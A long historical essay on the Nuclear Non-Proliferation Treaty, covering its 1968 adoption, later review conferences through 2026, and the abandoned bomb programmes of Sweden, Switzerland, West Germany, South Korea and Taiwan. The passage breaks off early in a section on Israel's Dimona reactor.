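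The resolution added little to the duties the Council already had under the UN Charter, and any permanent member could veto action. Communist China took over China's seat in 1971 and could then have vetoed any response to its own threats.

The superpowers could not agree on a joint promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none. In February 1968 the Americans proposed one with an exception for attacks supported by a nuclear power. The Soviet diplomat Vorontsov refused, because the promise would have protected West Germany even though American nuclear weapons were based there.

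Latin American governments had already obtained better terms in a regional treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had shown them that a superpower could bring nuclear weapons into their region, and in April 1963 the presidents of five countries called for a zone without them. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations, and governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in Mexico City on 14 February 1967. Members may not test, make, possess or store nuclear weapons, or let another state deploy them on their territory. The ban on hosting another state's weapons goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the historian Dunlap (2018) finds many of the same ideas in both treaties.

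Protocol II to the Treaty of Tlatelolco commits nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. The United States signed it on 1 April 1968. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans could still carry nuclear weapons through the zone, and did not sign until the late 1970s. The treaty was also weakened because Argentina and Brazil, the members with the most advanced nuclear industries, did not bring it fully into force until 1994.

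### The vote of June 1968 and the states that stayed out

The State Department planned its campaign at the United Nations around the difference between countries that could build a bomb and countries that could not. It aimed to isolate the few "near-nuclear" states, such as India, to keep them from influencing the many governments that had no prospect of nuclear weapons and the most to gain from the treaty.

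On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and Argentina, Brazil, France and India were among those abstaining. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than fifty other countries signed on 1 July. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed American ratification, and the treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970.

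Voting for the resolution did not commit a country to joining the treaty, and Israel voted in favour but never signed. The U.S. Department of State (2018) declassified ACDA's internal history of the negotiations, which has a chapter headed "Problem Countries" with sections on Australia, Brazil, West Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Romania and Yugoslavia. Six of the nine had signed by early 1970, although Italy, Japan and West Germany did not ratify until the mid-1970s.

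Refusals to sign the treaty led to other refusals. Pakistan told Japanese diplomats that it would not sign unless India did, and American officials expected Argentina and Chile to stay out if Brazil did. France publicly called the treaty a sham but privately assured Moscow that it would encourage West Germany to sign. France and China joined in 1992, and Argentina, Brazil and Chile joined later in the 1990s. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

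### A fair exchange, or collusion by the superpowers

Supporters usually describe the treaty as a bargain in which the non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. These states also received a promise that their neighbours would not acquire the weapons either, which was less visible but probably more valuable. Governments that had no hope of building nuclear weapons gave up very little in return.

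India objected that the treaty was discriminatory because it froze the number of nuclear states at five but let those five build as many weapons as they liked. In April 1968 Vikram Sarabhai, who ran India's atomic energy programme, told an American official that the treaty would be acceptable with a freeze on the superpowers' arsenals, stronger guarantees against nuclear threats, and the same rule for all countries on peaceful nuclear explosions.

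India also had a strategic reason to refuse. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told Canada's envoy in 1967 that, with China at her back and Pakistan nearby, she had to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. But the complaint about discrimination was more than an excuse, since Sarabhai, who made it, was arguing within his own government against an Indian nuclear explosion. It was also accurate, as the superpowers' arsenals grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. A fairer treaty may not have been available, though, since any agreement that stopped the spread without disarming the five nuclear powers would have treated states unequally. India would have gained less from joining than most members did, because China, the neighbour it feared, stayed outside the treaty and kept its weapons.

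In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman compare the superpowers to a cartel, a group of rival firms that agree not to compete. In the 1950s each superpower thought that arming its friends could strengthen its own side, but France and China became much harder to control once they got the bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that this experience led Washington and Moscow to cooperate in forcing reluctant states to stay non-nuclear.

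Their theory also depends on the bargain. Pressuring an ally has drawbacks for a superpower, so the superpowers could coerce a few states only if most complied willingly. Data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it supported the theory.

The negotiations fit this account fairly well. The superpowers wrote the first two articles between themselves and gave other countries general promises instead of the specific commitments they had asked for. Johnson ordered officials to stop helping the French nuclear programme in April 1964, six months before China's test, which fits Coe and Vaynman's account better than Miller's. But when McNamara and Johnson pushed for an agreement in 1966, they talked much more about India, which was not an ally, than about losing influence over allies. The political scientist Dane Swango, whose work Miller summarises, thinks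 the superpowers wanted to stop only West Germany and India and wrote a universal treaty as a polite way to do it.

These explanations can be compatible, because American officials wanted the treaty for several reasons. Fear of a cascade best explains why they wanted a rule for every country, and Coe and Vaynman best explain why the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to enforce it together. The claim that the treaty was a fair exchange is most convincing for the many small states that gave up nothing they could have used, and least convincing for India.

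### From indefinite extension to three failed reviews

The time limit that Italy and West Germany had obtained ran out in 1995. That May, the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. They also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab governments had wanted in return. The extension made the treaty more secure, but non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the nuclear powers did not disarm. At the 2000 review the members agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament, and in 2010 on a 64-point action plan.

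North Korea later used the right to withdraw that had worried the State Department in 1968. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts, it gave notice that it would leave. It suspended the notice one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving with immediate effect, claiming that only one day of the old notice remained. Many members doubted that this was valid, and the members have never settled whether North Korea is still bound by the treaty. The Security Council did not penalise the withdrawal, and North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

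Disarmament was also going backwards by the 2026 review. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired that February. This did not automatically breach Article VI, which requires good-faith negotiations but does not mention any particular agreement. However, the International Court of Justice held in a 1996 advisory opinion that states must both pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The longer Washington and Moscow go without talks on a replacement, the harder it is for them to claim they are meeting that obligation.

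The 2026 review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May and ended without an agreed document. The 2015 conference had failed because the United States rejected a plan for a meeting on the Middle East zone, and the 2022 conference because Russia objected to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities.

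The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward, so no country formally blocked it. The text was already weak by then. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the drafters had removed an expression of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for American and Russian talks on a successor to New START.

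Observers disagree about how serious the problem is. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that a single regional dispute held up the whole conference, as in 2015 and 2022, and that reviews should not focus on such issues. The Chatham House comment *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that this failure was different from the last one because several countries were ready to obstruct agreement and the five recognised nuclear powers were divided. Viet's account gives some support to both views, since he called the Iran sentence a very important reason for the deadlock but said there were difficulties in other sections too.

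The failure changed very little legally. The treaty has had no expiry date since 1995, so members do not have to renew it at each review. On 23 May, Iran had the same duty not to acquire nuclear weapons as the day before, and the five nuclear powers had the same duty to negotiate. Inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency remain in force. The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010 remain political commitments, although nobody has renewed them.

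The members lost a chance to agree on what their obligations mean. Under international law, lawyers interpreting a treaty take into account later agreements among its members, and a consensus document can be evidence of such an agreement. The members last adopted one in 2010, before the attacks on Iran's inspected plants and the end of New START. A government that wanted to leave could also cite repeated failure to reach consensus as one reason, since Article X lets each state judge for itself whether "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. It would still have to give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the other members and the Security Council.

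## 1955–1980: Countries that could have built the bomb and did not

Several governments that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had spent years preparing to build a bomb, and at least two continued after ratifying it. Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan each did enough to worry American officials. If anyone prevented a cascade of new nuclear states, there should be evidence in countries like these, where researchers can find out who wanted the bomb, how close they got, and whether voters, budgets or a foreign government stopped them.

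### Sweden

Sweden belonged to no alliance and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. Eleven days after Hiroshima, its military command asked FOA, the new defence research institute, what anyone knew about the atomic bomb. FOA reported in 1948 that the prospects for a Swedish bomb were good, because the country had capable scientists and large deposits of low-grade uranium. The following year it agreed with AB Atomenergi, the state-controlled company for civilian nuclear power, that the company would build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium while FOA handled the weapons research. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes a civilian programme designed so that parliament could easily switch it to making weapons.

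Swedish engineers chose reactors that used heavy water and natural uranium. Sweden could mine the uranium itself, so it would not have to buy enriched uranium from the United States and promise to use it peacefully. Such reactors also make plutonium well suited to bombs. In 1955 FOA, Sweden's defence research institute, concluded that it could build a weapon if it had the plutonium. Its scientists planned for 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invading army.

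By then the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, had called publicly for Swedish nuclear weapons. The Conservatives agreed with him, but the governing Social Democrats were divided. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, had studied physics at university and at first favoured the bomb. The party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, opposed it.

In February 1956 Erlander asked the party's board to put off the decision. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technology, and that a Swedish bomb would make disarmament talks harder. A delay also helped both sides, since opponents could campaign while the engineers carried on. Thorsson announced that her federation would publicly oppose the bomb, and she and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out of the meeting. The board agreed to wait until 1958.

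In 1958 parliament put off the decision again and gave FOA more money for "protection research", meaning work on how to defend the country against nuclear attack. A party committee chaired by Erlander then recommended waiting until at least the mid-1960s. The committee ruled out research aimed directly at making weapons, but FOA went on studying bomb designs and their cost. Jonter concludes that protection research served in practice as a cover for keeping the option open.

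Swedish opponents of the bomb used the time better than its supporters did. In 1958, twenty-one writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national campaign. The campaign kept communists off its platforms so that nobody could dismiss it as Soviet propaganda. From 1961 a younger group organised illegal sit-downs and, as CND did in Britain, marches between cities. Between 1957 and 1965, the share of Swedes who wanted the bomb fell from 40 to 17 per cent, while the share against it rose from 36 to 69 per cent.

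Rosengren, in *Gendering Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that gender roles and ideas of masculinity heavily influence nuclear policy. The Swedish debate partly supports this, since women led the opposition inside the governing party. But the foreign minister, Östen Undén, also firmly opposed the bomb, and he had more direct influence on Prime Minister Erlander. In 1961 Erlander told Undén that he now thought a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable.

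The armed forces also lost interest, largely because of money. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear budget. The air force feared that paying for a bomb would mean losing the new fighter aircraft it was developing. In 1965 the supreme commander said the question was political and asked only for research funds.

American policy made the bomb more expensive to pursue. At the end of the 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium, making the light-water reactors that use it cheaper to run than Sweden's heavy-water design. Buyers had to promise not to use the fuel for weapons. Sweden was also buying American missiles, which gave the United States more leverage over it. By 1960 the American government firmly opposed a Swedish bomb because it feared that other countries would follow if a peaceful democracy built one.

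Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968. How close it was to a bomb by then is disputed. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010) estimates that Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years. In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson claimed that the country had been only six months away in 1965, and that a small circle had deceived parliament. A government inquiry rejected nearly all of Larsson's claims in 1987, finding that the defence research institute FOA had never used more than half a kilogram of plutonium, none of it weapons-grade.

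The inquiry's head came from the defence ministry, so he was hardly neutral on whether the ministry's own institute had broken the rules. But Larsson's figure of six months is hard to believe, because Sweden had no reprocessing plant and no secure supply of heavy water. The inquiry also confirmed that, until 1968, a secondary purpose of the research was to keep open the option of making weapons.

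Writers also disagree about whether the United States promised to protect Sweden. In an opinion piece for the Spectator, Wennstrom writes that Sweden shelved the bomb partly because the United States promised a nuclear guarantee, and also because of the bomb's cost and the danger of a split among the Social Democrats. Jonter finds no evidence that Washington ever made the Swedish government such a promise. A secret American policy paper of 1960 did say that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, and Swedish officers seem to have guessed this from American behaviour. Their expectation of American help, even without a promise, may have made it easier for them to give up the bomb.

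Jonter thinks Sweden would hardly have stopped pursuing the bomb without Erlander's skilful management. That may give Erlander too much credit for planning the outcome, since he began as a supporter and spent years unsure. But his delays prevented anyone from committing the country to a bomb while the military and the public still favoured one.

### Switzerland

Switzerland was also neutral, and its work on a bomb never went much beyond studies and a stock of uranium. Its defence minister told parliament in 1946 that the government was not planning nuclear weapons, although a commission of scientists already had secret instructions that suggested otherwise. Stussi-Lauterburg (1996) recounts this history from internal government files in *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament*.

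On 11 July 1958 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, declared that the army needed the most effective weapons to protect the country's independence and neutrality, and that "this includes nuclear weapons". The cabinet stated a principle and ordered more studies, but it did not order a bomb. That October a senior foreign ministry lawyer, Rudolf Bindschedler, told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep their monopoly. Swiss officials were thinking mainly of a German bomb.

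The general staff was more eager. In March 1960 its chief, Jakob Annasohn, asked for permission to seek commercial offers for nuclear weapons from the Americans, the British and even the Soviets, and to propose joint tests to France and Sweden. The cabinet refused.

Swiss opponents of the bomb used popular initiatives, which let citizens force a national vote on a change to the constitution. On 1 April 1962 voters rejected a complete ban on nuclear weapons by 537,138 to 286,895, with about 65 per cent against. In May 1963 they also rejected, by 451,238 to 274,061, a Social Democratic proposal that any decision to acquire the weapons should go to a referendum. The cabinet had argued that voters could not judge the question without access to military secrets. The two results did not authorise a bomb, but they left the government free to build one without another popular vote.

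The planners took this as encouragement. In November 1963 they estimated that weapons made from enriched uranium would cost 720 million francs over 35 years, and plutonium weapons 2.1 billion over 27 years. By the following spring they wanted 50 bombs for the air force's new Mirage fighters. They had also studied testing a device underground at a site where the army could seal off everything within two or three kilometres.

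The purchase of Mirage fighters ended these Swiss plans for nuclear weapons. Parliament had approved 871 million francs for 100 aircraft, and on 24 April 1964 the cabinet asked for about 570 million more. That same day Annasohn, the chief of the general staff, requested 20 million francs for nuclear work over three years. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the government had misled parliament about the Mirage, and the order shrank to 57 aircraft. Annasohn and the commander of the air force left their posts. The cabinet allowed the general staff one expert instead of the 20 million francs.

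Switzerland took another 24 years to end its work on nuclear weapons altogether. In 1968 the military staff estimated that an arsenal of 400 warheads would cost 100 to 175 million francs a year, but the defence minister, Nello Celio, was sceptical. That July he moved to the finance ministry, which soon refused even 1.5 million francs for work on centrifuges. Switzerland signed the NPT in November 1969 and ratified it in March 1977.

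A secret committee kept studying how Switzerland could remain a threshold state in case the Non-Proliferation Treaty collapsed. It met 27 times between 1969 and 1988. Its members discussed how to buy a reserve of uranium, apparently unaware that the state already had five and a half tons in a powder factory. A magazine had revealed the store in 1958. On 1 November 1988 the defence minister, Arnold Koller, dissolved the committee at its own request.

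The Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019) gives the Mirage affair and pressure from the superpowers as reasons the programme failed. Stussi-Lauterburg finds only hints of American unease in the files he used, and thinks Washington worried less about Switzerland itself than about the example it might set. American archives may hold more. But the dates fit a domestic explanation, because the cabinet cut the programme back within weeks of the Mirage affair and four years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

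The Swiss will vote on nuclear weapons again, this time on a proposal to join the UN treaty that prohibits them. The Federal Council's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026) recommends that voters reject the proposal.

### West Germany

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, in return for sovereignty and membership of NATO. The promise did not cover weapons made elsewhere, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer maintained that it held only as long as circumstances remained unchanged. He told Kennedy so in 1961.

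Adenauer's interest in a bomb grew when he doubted the Americans. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Eisenhower's officials denied it, but that autumn Adenauer wrote that American troops would leave Germany within three or four years. In October he made Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, minister of defence. In 1957 West Germany secretly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons, which would have used the gap in the 1954 promise. Charles de Gaulle ended the project when he returned to power in June 1958, because he wanted a purely French bomb.

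Meanwhile the government wanted the new West German army to have tactical nuclear weapons, which the Americans would supply and control. On 5 April 1957 Adenauer told journalists that these were little more than a development of artillery. The country's leading physicists had already tried in private to change Strauss's mind. According to the University of Göttingen, after Adenauer's remark they published a statement written mainly by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker.

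Eighteen West German scientists, including Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, signed the *Göttingen Declaration* of April 12, 1957 (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957). They pointed out that a tactical bomb has the same destructive effects as any other atomic bomb, urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons voluntarily, and refused to help make, test or use them.

This was more than a protest, since a West German bomb would have needed people like them. But it did not change the government's immediate policy. In 1958 parliament approved aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and the secret project with France and Italy went ahead until de Gaulle cancelled it. A determined government could also have hired younger physicists. The declaration's main effect was probably on the public, as it gave the West German movement against nuclear weapons the support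 of the country's most respected scientists.

There is little sign of an actual West German weapons programme after 1958. American officials spent much of 1962 looking for secret nuclear cooperation between West Germany and France and found no concrete evidence. The embassy in Bonn reported no deliberate plan to build a bomb, but advised Washington to assume a "latent intention" that any responsible German leader would keep in the back of his mind. Adenauer and his successors did little to remove the doubt, and this uncertainty helped them get a larger say in NATO's nuclear planning.

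Scholars disagree about whether American pressure ended West Germany's interest in the bomb. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a promise of protection was not enough, and that the United States may also have needed to threaten to abandon its ally. An ally in danger will want both protection and a bomb, because no government can be certain that its protector will still be there in twenty years. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the argument convincing and repeats Gerzhoy's count that twelve of twenty-seven countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Some, including West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, had American troops and nuclear weapons on their soil.

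Miller also raises two difficulties with Gerzhoy's argument. First, Gerzhoy does not make clear how much reassurance has to accompany a threat, and Bonn's interest in nuclear weapons revived when Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. Second, it is unclear why Bonn began pursuing nuclear weapons if it could foresee the American reaction. Miller answers that Washington earned a reputation for punishing would-be nuclear states only in the 1970s.

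The main objection to Gerzhoy's argument is that the threat was hard to carry out. Withdrawing American troops would have exposed the rest of Western Europe and might have pushed the Germans towards building the bomb. West Germany was also becoming too rich for economic pressure to work well. Washington did put Bonn under heavy pressure in the mid-1960s, but mainly over money. McNamara linked the number of American troops to West German purchases of American arms. Johnson refused to ease the payments in September 1966, and Ludwig Erhard's government fell that autumn.

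The 1969 election settled whether West Germany would sign the NPT. *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne, 2026) describes how Strauss led the opposition to the treaty because he feared it would leave Germany "boxed in", while Willy Brandt, the foreign minister and leader of the Social Democrats, supported it. Both men served in the coalition government, which could not agree to sign. Brandt became chancellor after the September election and signed in November. He wanted better relations with Moscow and Eastern Europe, which he could hardly have achieved while refusing the treaty. Parliament did not ratify it until 1975.

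American power had probably narrowed West Germany's choice long before Brandt made it. A West German bomb would have risked the alliance on which the country's survival depended, and politicians in Bonn knew this without constant reminders. American protection and pressure probably kept an undecided government from choosing to build a bomb, but the claim that Washington "thwarted" a West German attempt to build its own is too strong, because there is little evidence of one after 1958.

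### South Korea

South Korea had stronger reasons to want a bomb than any of the European countries. It faced a hostile North Korea across a ceasefire line, and the United States appeared to be leaving. In July 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that Asian allies would have to supply most of the troops for their own defence. In 1971 he withdrew one of the two American infantry divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 soldiers, over President Park Chung-hee's objections.

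Park, who had taken power in a military coup in 1961, set up a secret committee in the early 1970s to acquire advanced weapons, and it chose the plutonium route. South Korea planned to buy reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France, officially for its civilian power programme, and to develop missiles at the same time. India's test in May 1974 led Canada and the United States to examine such orders more closely. By the end of that year the American embassy in Seoul had concluded that South Korea was in the first stages of a weapons programme.

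South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 under Canadian and American pressure, but kept its contract with the French. Saigon fell to North Vietnam a week later, and Park saw what could happen to an Asian ally the United States had stopped defending. In June he told an American newspaper columnist that South Korea would develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

Washington first asked Seoul to cancel the French plant, but Seoul refused. Washington then used South Korea's plans for nuclear power as leverage, since they depended on American loans and reactors. Congress held up financing for the country's second power reactor. In December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked officials in Seoul whether the plant was worth endangering their entire military and economic partnership with the United States. He also offered benefits in return for cancelling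 it, including help with civilian nuclear technology. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Four months later Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld warned his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review the entire relationship if Seoul kept trying to build a bomb.

South Korea had produced no fissile material by this point, and without the French plant it had no quick way to get any. But Park did not give up completely. A new institute continued related work on nuclear fuel, and the missile programme led to a successful test in 1978. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would withdraw the remaining American ground troops, which gave Park a new reason to doubt American protection just as Washington was demanding restraint. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979.

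That October the head of South Korean intelligence shot Park dead. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power soon afterwards, needed American recognition and closed down what remained of the programme in the early 1980s. Some scientists kept experimenting, and in 2004 the government admitted to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that researchers had separated a trace of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

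It is still uncertain whether Park meant to build a bomb or to frighten Washington into keeping its troops in South Korea. He could have wanted both, and his willingness to give up the plant fits either aim. The American threats clearly ended the French purchase, because the cancellation followed them so closely and Park had no other reason to give way then. Ending the programme for good also took his death, a successor who needed American approval, and Carter's retreat from his plan to withdraw the troops.

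### Taiwan

Taiwan's government had lost the Chinese civil war to the Communists in 1949, and in October 1964 Communist China tested a nuclear bomb. Within a few years Taiwan's military research institute had drawn up a plan, estimated to cost about $140 million, for a heavy-water reactor and a plant to extract plutonium. The physicist Wu Ta-you, who advised President Chiang Kai-shek on science, argued that it was too costly and likely to provoke both Beijing and Washington. Chiang dropped the plan in that form. But a nuclear research institute with close links to the military carried on, and in 1969 it bought a Canadian reactor of the same type that India had used to make its plutonium. The reactor started up in 1973.

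Taiwan had ratified the NPT in January 1970. In 1971 it lost its United Nations seat to Beijing and, as a result, its IAEA membership, but inspectors kept visiting under an arrangement that included the United States. Washington also did its own monitoring. It discouraged European companies from selling Taiwan a reprocessing plant, so the institute began building a small reprocessing laboratory.

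In 1976 inspectors found gaps in the reactor's records, and American newspapers reported that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel. In September the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised that Taiwan would do no reprocessing. American officials did not trust this promise, and in 1977 they insisted that Taiwan shut down the reactor for a time, dismantle the laboratory and send its separated plutonium to the United States. Taiwan agreed because it bought its arms and reactor fuel from the Americans and had no other protector.

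Taiwan gained a new reason to want a bomb when the United States recognised the government in Beijing on 1 January 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. Work at the institute resumed in the 1980s, including on another laboratory for separating plutonium.

The Americans knew about this because Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, was working for the CIA. In January 1988 the agency took him and his family to the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same week. American officials demanded that his successor, Lee Teng-hui, who had been in office for only days, end the programme immediately. By the end of March Taiwan had shut the reactor down for good, and it dismantled the new laboratory.

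Historians have found it hard to establish what Chiang Ching-kuo wanted, and the files that could settle the question remain largely closed. Officials from the time have said that he wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly but had decided not to build one. Chang believed that the generals might go further, and estimated that Taiwan was within a year or two of a weapon. He has defended what he did as a way of preventing a war, though many people in Taiwan regard him as a traitor. There is little doubt that Taiwan stopped the programme in 1977 and again in 1988 because the United States made it do so.

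### Five shorter cases

Forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s also worried about the five countries in this table, or at least listed some of them as able to build a bomb.

| Country | Peak activity | When it ended | Main reason usually given | Ratified the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Tried to buy British bombs around 1960. In 1969–71 planned a power reactor at Jervis Bay that could have made weapons plutonium | 1971 | Cost, and a change of prime minister | 1973 |
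| Italy | The secret project with France and West Germany, 1957–58 | 1958 | De Gaulle withdrew France. NATO's nuclear sharing gave Italy a substitute | 1975 |
| Japan | Secret official studies of whether to build a bomb, 1967–70 | About 1970 | The American umbrella, public opposition, and the likely reaction of neighbours | 1976 |
| Egypt | A Soviet research reactor from 1961, and attempts to get weapons or help from Moscow and Beijing | Soon after the 1967 war, or 1971 | Lack of money and suppliers after the defeat by Israel | 1981 |
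| Yugoslavia | Reprocessing research in the 1950s, and a second programme from 1974, after India's test | Early 1960s, and again by 1987 | Cost, and the death of President Tito, its main supporter, in 1980 | 1970 |

Most of these programmes were small. Jervis Bay never got beyond site clearing. Japan's studies were reports the government commissioned from academics, who concluded that the country could make a few plutonium bombs but would lose more security than it gained.

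Japan is the usual example of an ally that did not need a bomb because the United States promised to protect it with its own. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, reports that the political scientist Etel Solingen disputes this. She finds little connection between how reliable the American promise looked and how interested Japan was in nuclear weapons. She also notes that Egypt gave up pursuing them in 1971 without a guarantee from anyone. She argues that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment avoid a nuclear weapons project because it would put both at risk. This explanation fits Japan well and helps explain why a threat to cut off loans worked on South Korea. It fits Egypt less well, because Egypt opened to foreign investment after 1971.

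### Decisions at home, pressure from outside

Sweden and Switzerland ended their programmes mainly by their own choice. American fuel prices and disapproval influenced Sweden, but party members, voters and generals had largely turned against the bomb by the time it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, stopped when the United States threatened to withhold things they could not do without. West Germany made its own decision in 1969, but its dependence on American protection limited its options.

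In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans counts only seventeen "dedicated" weapons projects in history, meaning those to which a country's top leaders clearly committed. All of those begun before 1970 succeeded. His count excludes Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany, which explored building a bomb but never decided to.

This supports the view that a cascade was never likely, but some of the hesitation depended on restraint in other countries. Swiss policy in 1958 was to reconsider if the three-power monopoly broke down, and the secret committee that lasted until 1988 existed in case Germany armed itself and the treaty failed. If West Germany had built a bomb in the 1960s, the Swiss general staff would have had a much stronger case for doing the same, and perhaps the Swedish general staff would have too. American efforts to reassure and restrain West Germany may therefore have influenced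 neighbours that Washington never had to threaten.

In Sweden, the treaty formalized a choice that Erlander had made several years earlier. Switzerland's weapons policy had already run out of money and support, and the treaty made abandoning it a legal commitment. West Germany made its decision by signing, because until then Bonn had avoided any promise to the Soviet Union.

Potter reports Solingen's finding that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had all chosen to remain without nuclear weapons before they ratified the treaty. This is reasonable for Japan, but the dates count against it for the other two. South Korea ratified nine months before it cancelled the French plant. Taiwan ratified three years before its Canadian reactor started up and eighteen years before the programme ended. The treaty did not stop either government, but it brought inspectors to Taiwan's reactor, where they found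 the first irregularities, and it allowed American diplomats to demand that both governments keep their promise.

### The umbrella in 2026

Doubts about American protection made West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan interested in a bomb, and those doubts have returned. North Korea now has nuclear warheads and missiles that can probably reach American cities, so South Koreans wonder whether the United States would risk one of those cities to defend Seoul. President Donald Trump has also questioned what the United States gets from its allies in Asia and Europe.

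Payne argues that Germany's nuclear question, which Brandt seemed to have settled in 1969, is open again. Friedrich Merz, now chancellor, called in February 2025 for talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection, but he has ruled out a German bomb. Germany renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty that allowed it to reunite, this time without the loophole for weapons made abroad. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* points to another option, which Adenauer did not have. Germany is buying long-range conventional missiles and missile defences, which could give it some of the military effect of nuclear weapons without breaking any promise.

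France has made the most concrete offer. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would build more warheads and invited Germany and other European partners to take part in its nuclear exercises. Only the French president would decide whether to use the weapons, so allies would have to trust another country's leader to risk destruction on their behalf. Adenauer saw the same weakness in the American guarantee. France's arsenal is also far smaller than the American one. American bombs remain in Europe, so for now the French offer supplements the American guarantee.

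Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, which gave it a written guarantee of the protection its officers had only guessed it would receive in the 1960s. Wennstrom notes that Sweden could still leave the NPT if it judged that its "supreme interests" were in danger. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told his parliament in March 2025 that the country should look at opportunities related to nuclear weapons, but his government has since shown more interest in the French offer than in a Polish bomb. None of these countries is known to have started a weapons programme.

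Public support for a national bomb is much stronger in South Korea, where polls regularly find about seven in ten people in favour. Support falls considerably when pollsters mention sanctions or the loss of the American alliance. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that his country might build its own weapons. Three months later, he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT in return for a new committee with the Americans on nuclear planning and more visible visits by American submarines and bombers. NATO had offered West Germany much the same in the 1960s. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, opposes a South Korean bomb.

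In 1976 Washington put its whole alliance with South Korea at stake to stop it from buying one reprocessing plant. In November 2025 the Trump administration agreed to support a process leading to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea for peaceful purposes, along with the building of nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea has about two dozen power reactors to fuel, and any new plants would come under IAEA inspection. But the plants would also give it the means to make fissile material for weapons, which Park never obtained, and shorten the time it would need to build a bomb if it stopped trusting the American nuclear umbrella.

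## 1960–1980: Israel, India and the export rules that followed

Israel and India both obtained nuclear weapons material while the United States was trying to stop the spread of the bomb. Both used foreign-supplied reactors that they described as peaceful.

### Dimona

In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Cohen and Burr (2025) write in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* that the two countries also planned a six-storey underground plant there to separate plutonium, which very few people in either country knew about. Norway supplied heavy water for the reactor, and Israel promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Heavy Water Cheaters*.

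American officials discovered the project in late 1960. That December, a committee of nuclear intelligence analysts reported that Dimona would include a plutonium separation plant. According to *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024), this was the only American report of the period to say so plainly. Later estimates treated Israel as not yet having decided whether to build the plant. The finding may have disappeared because only a few people had seen the 1960 report, but nobody has established the reason.

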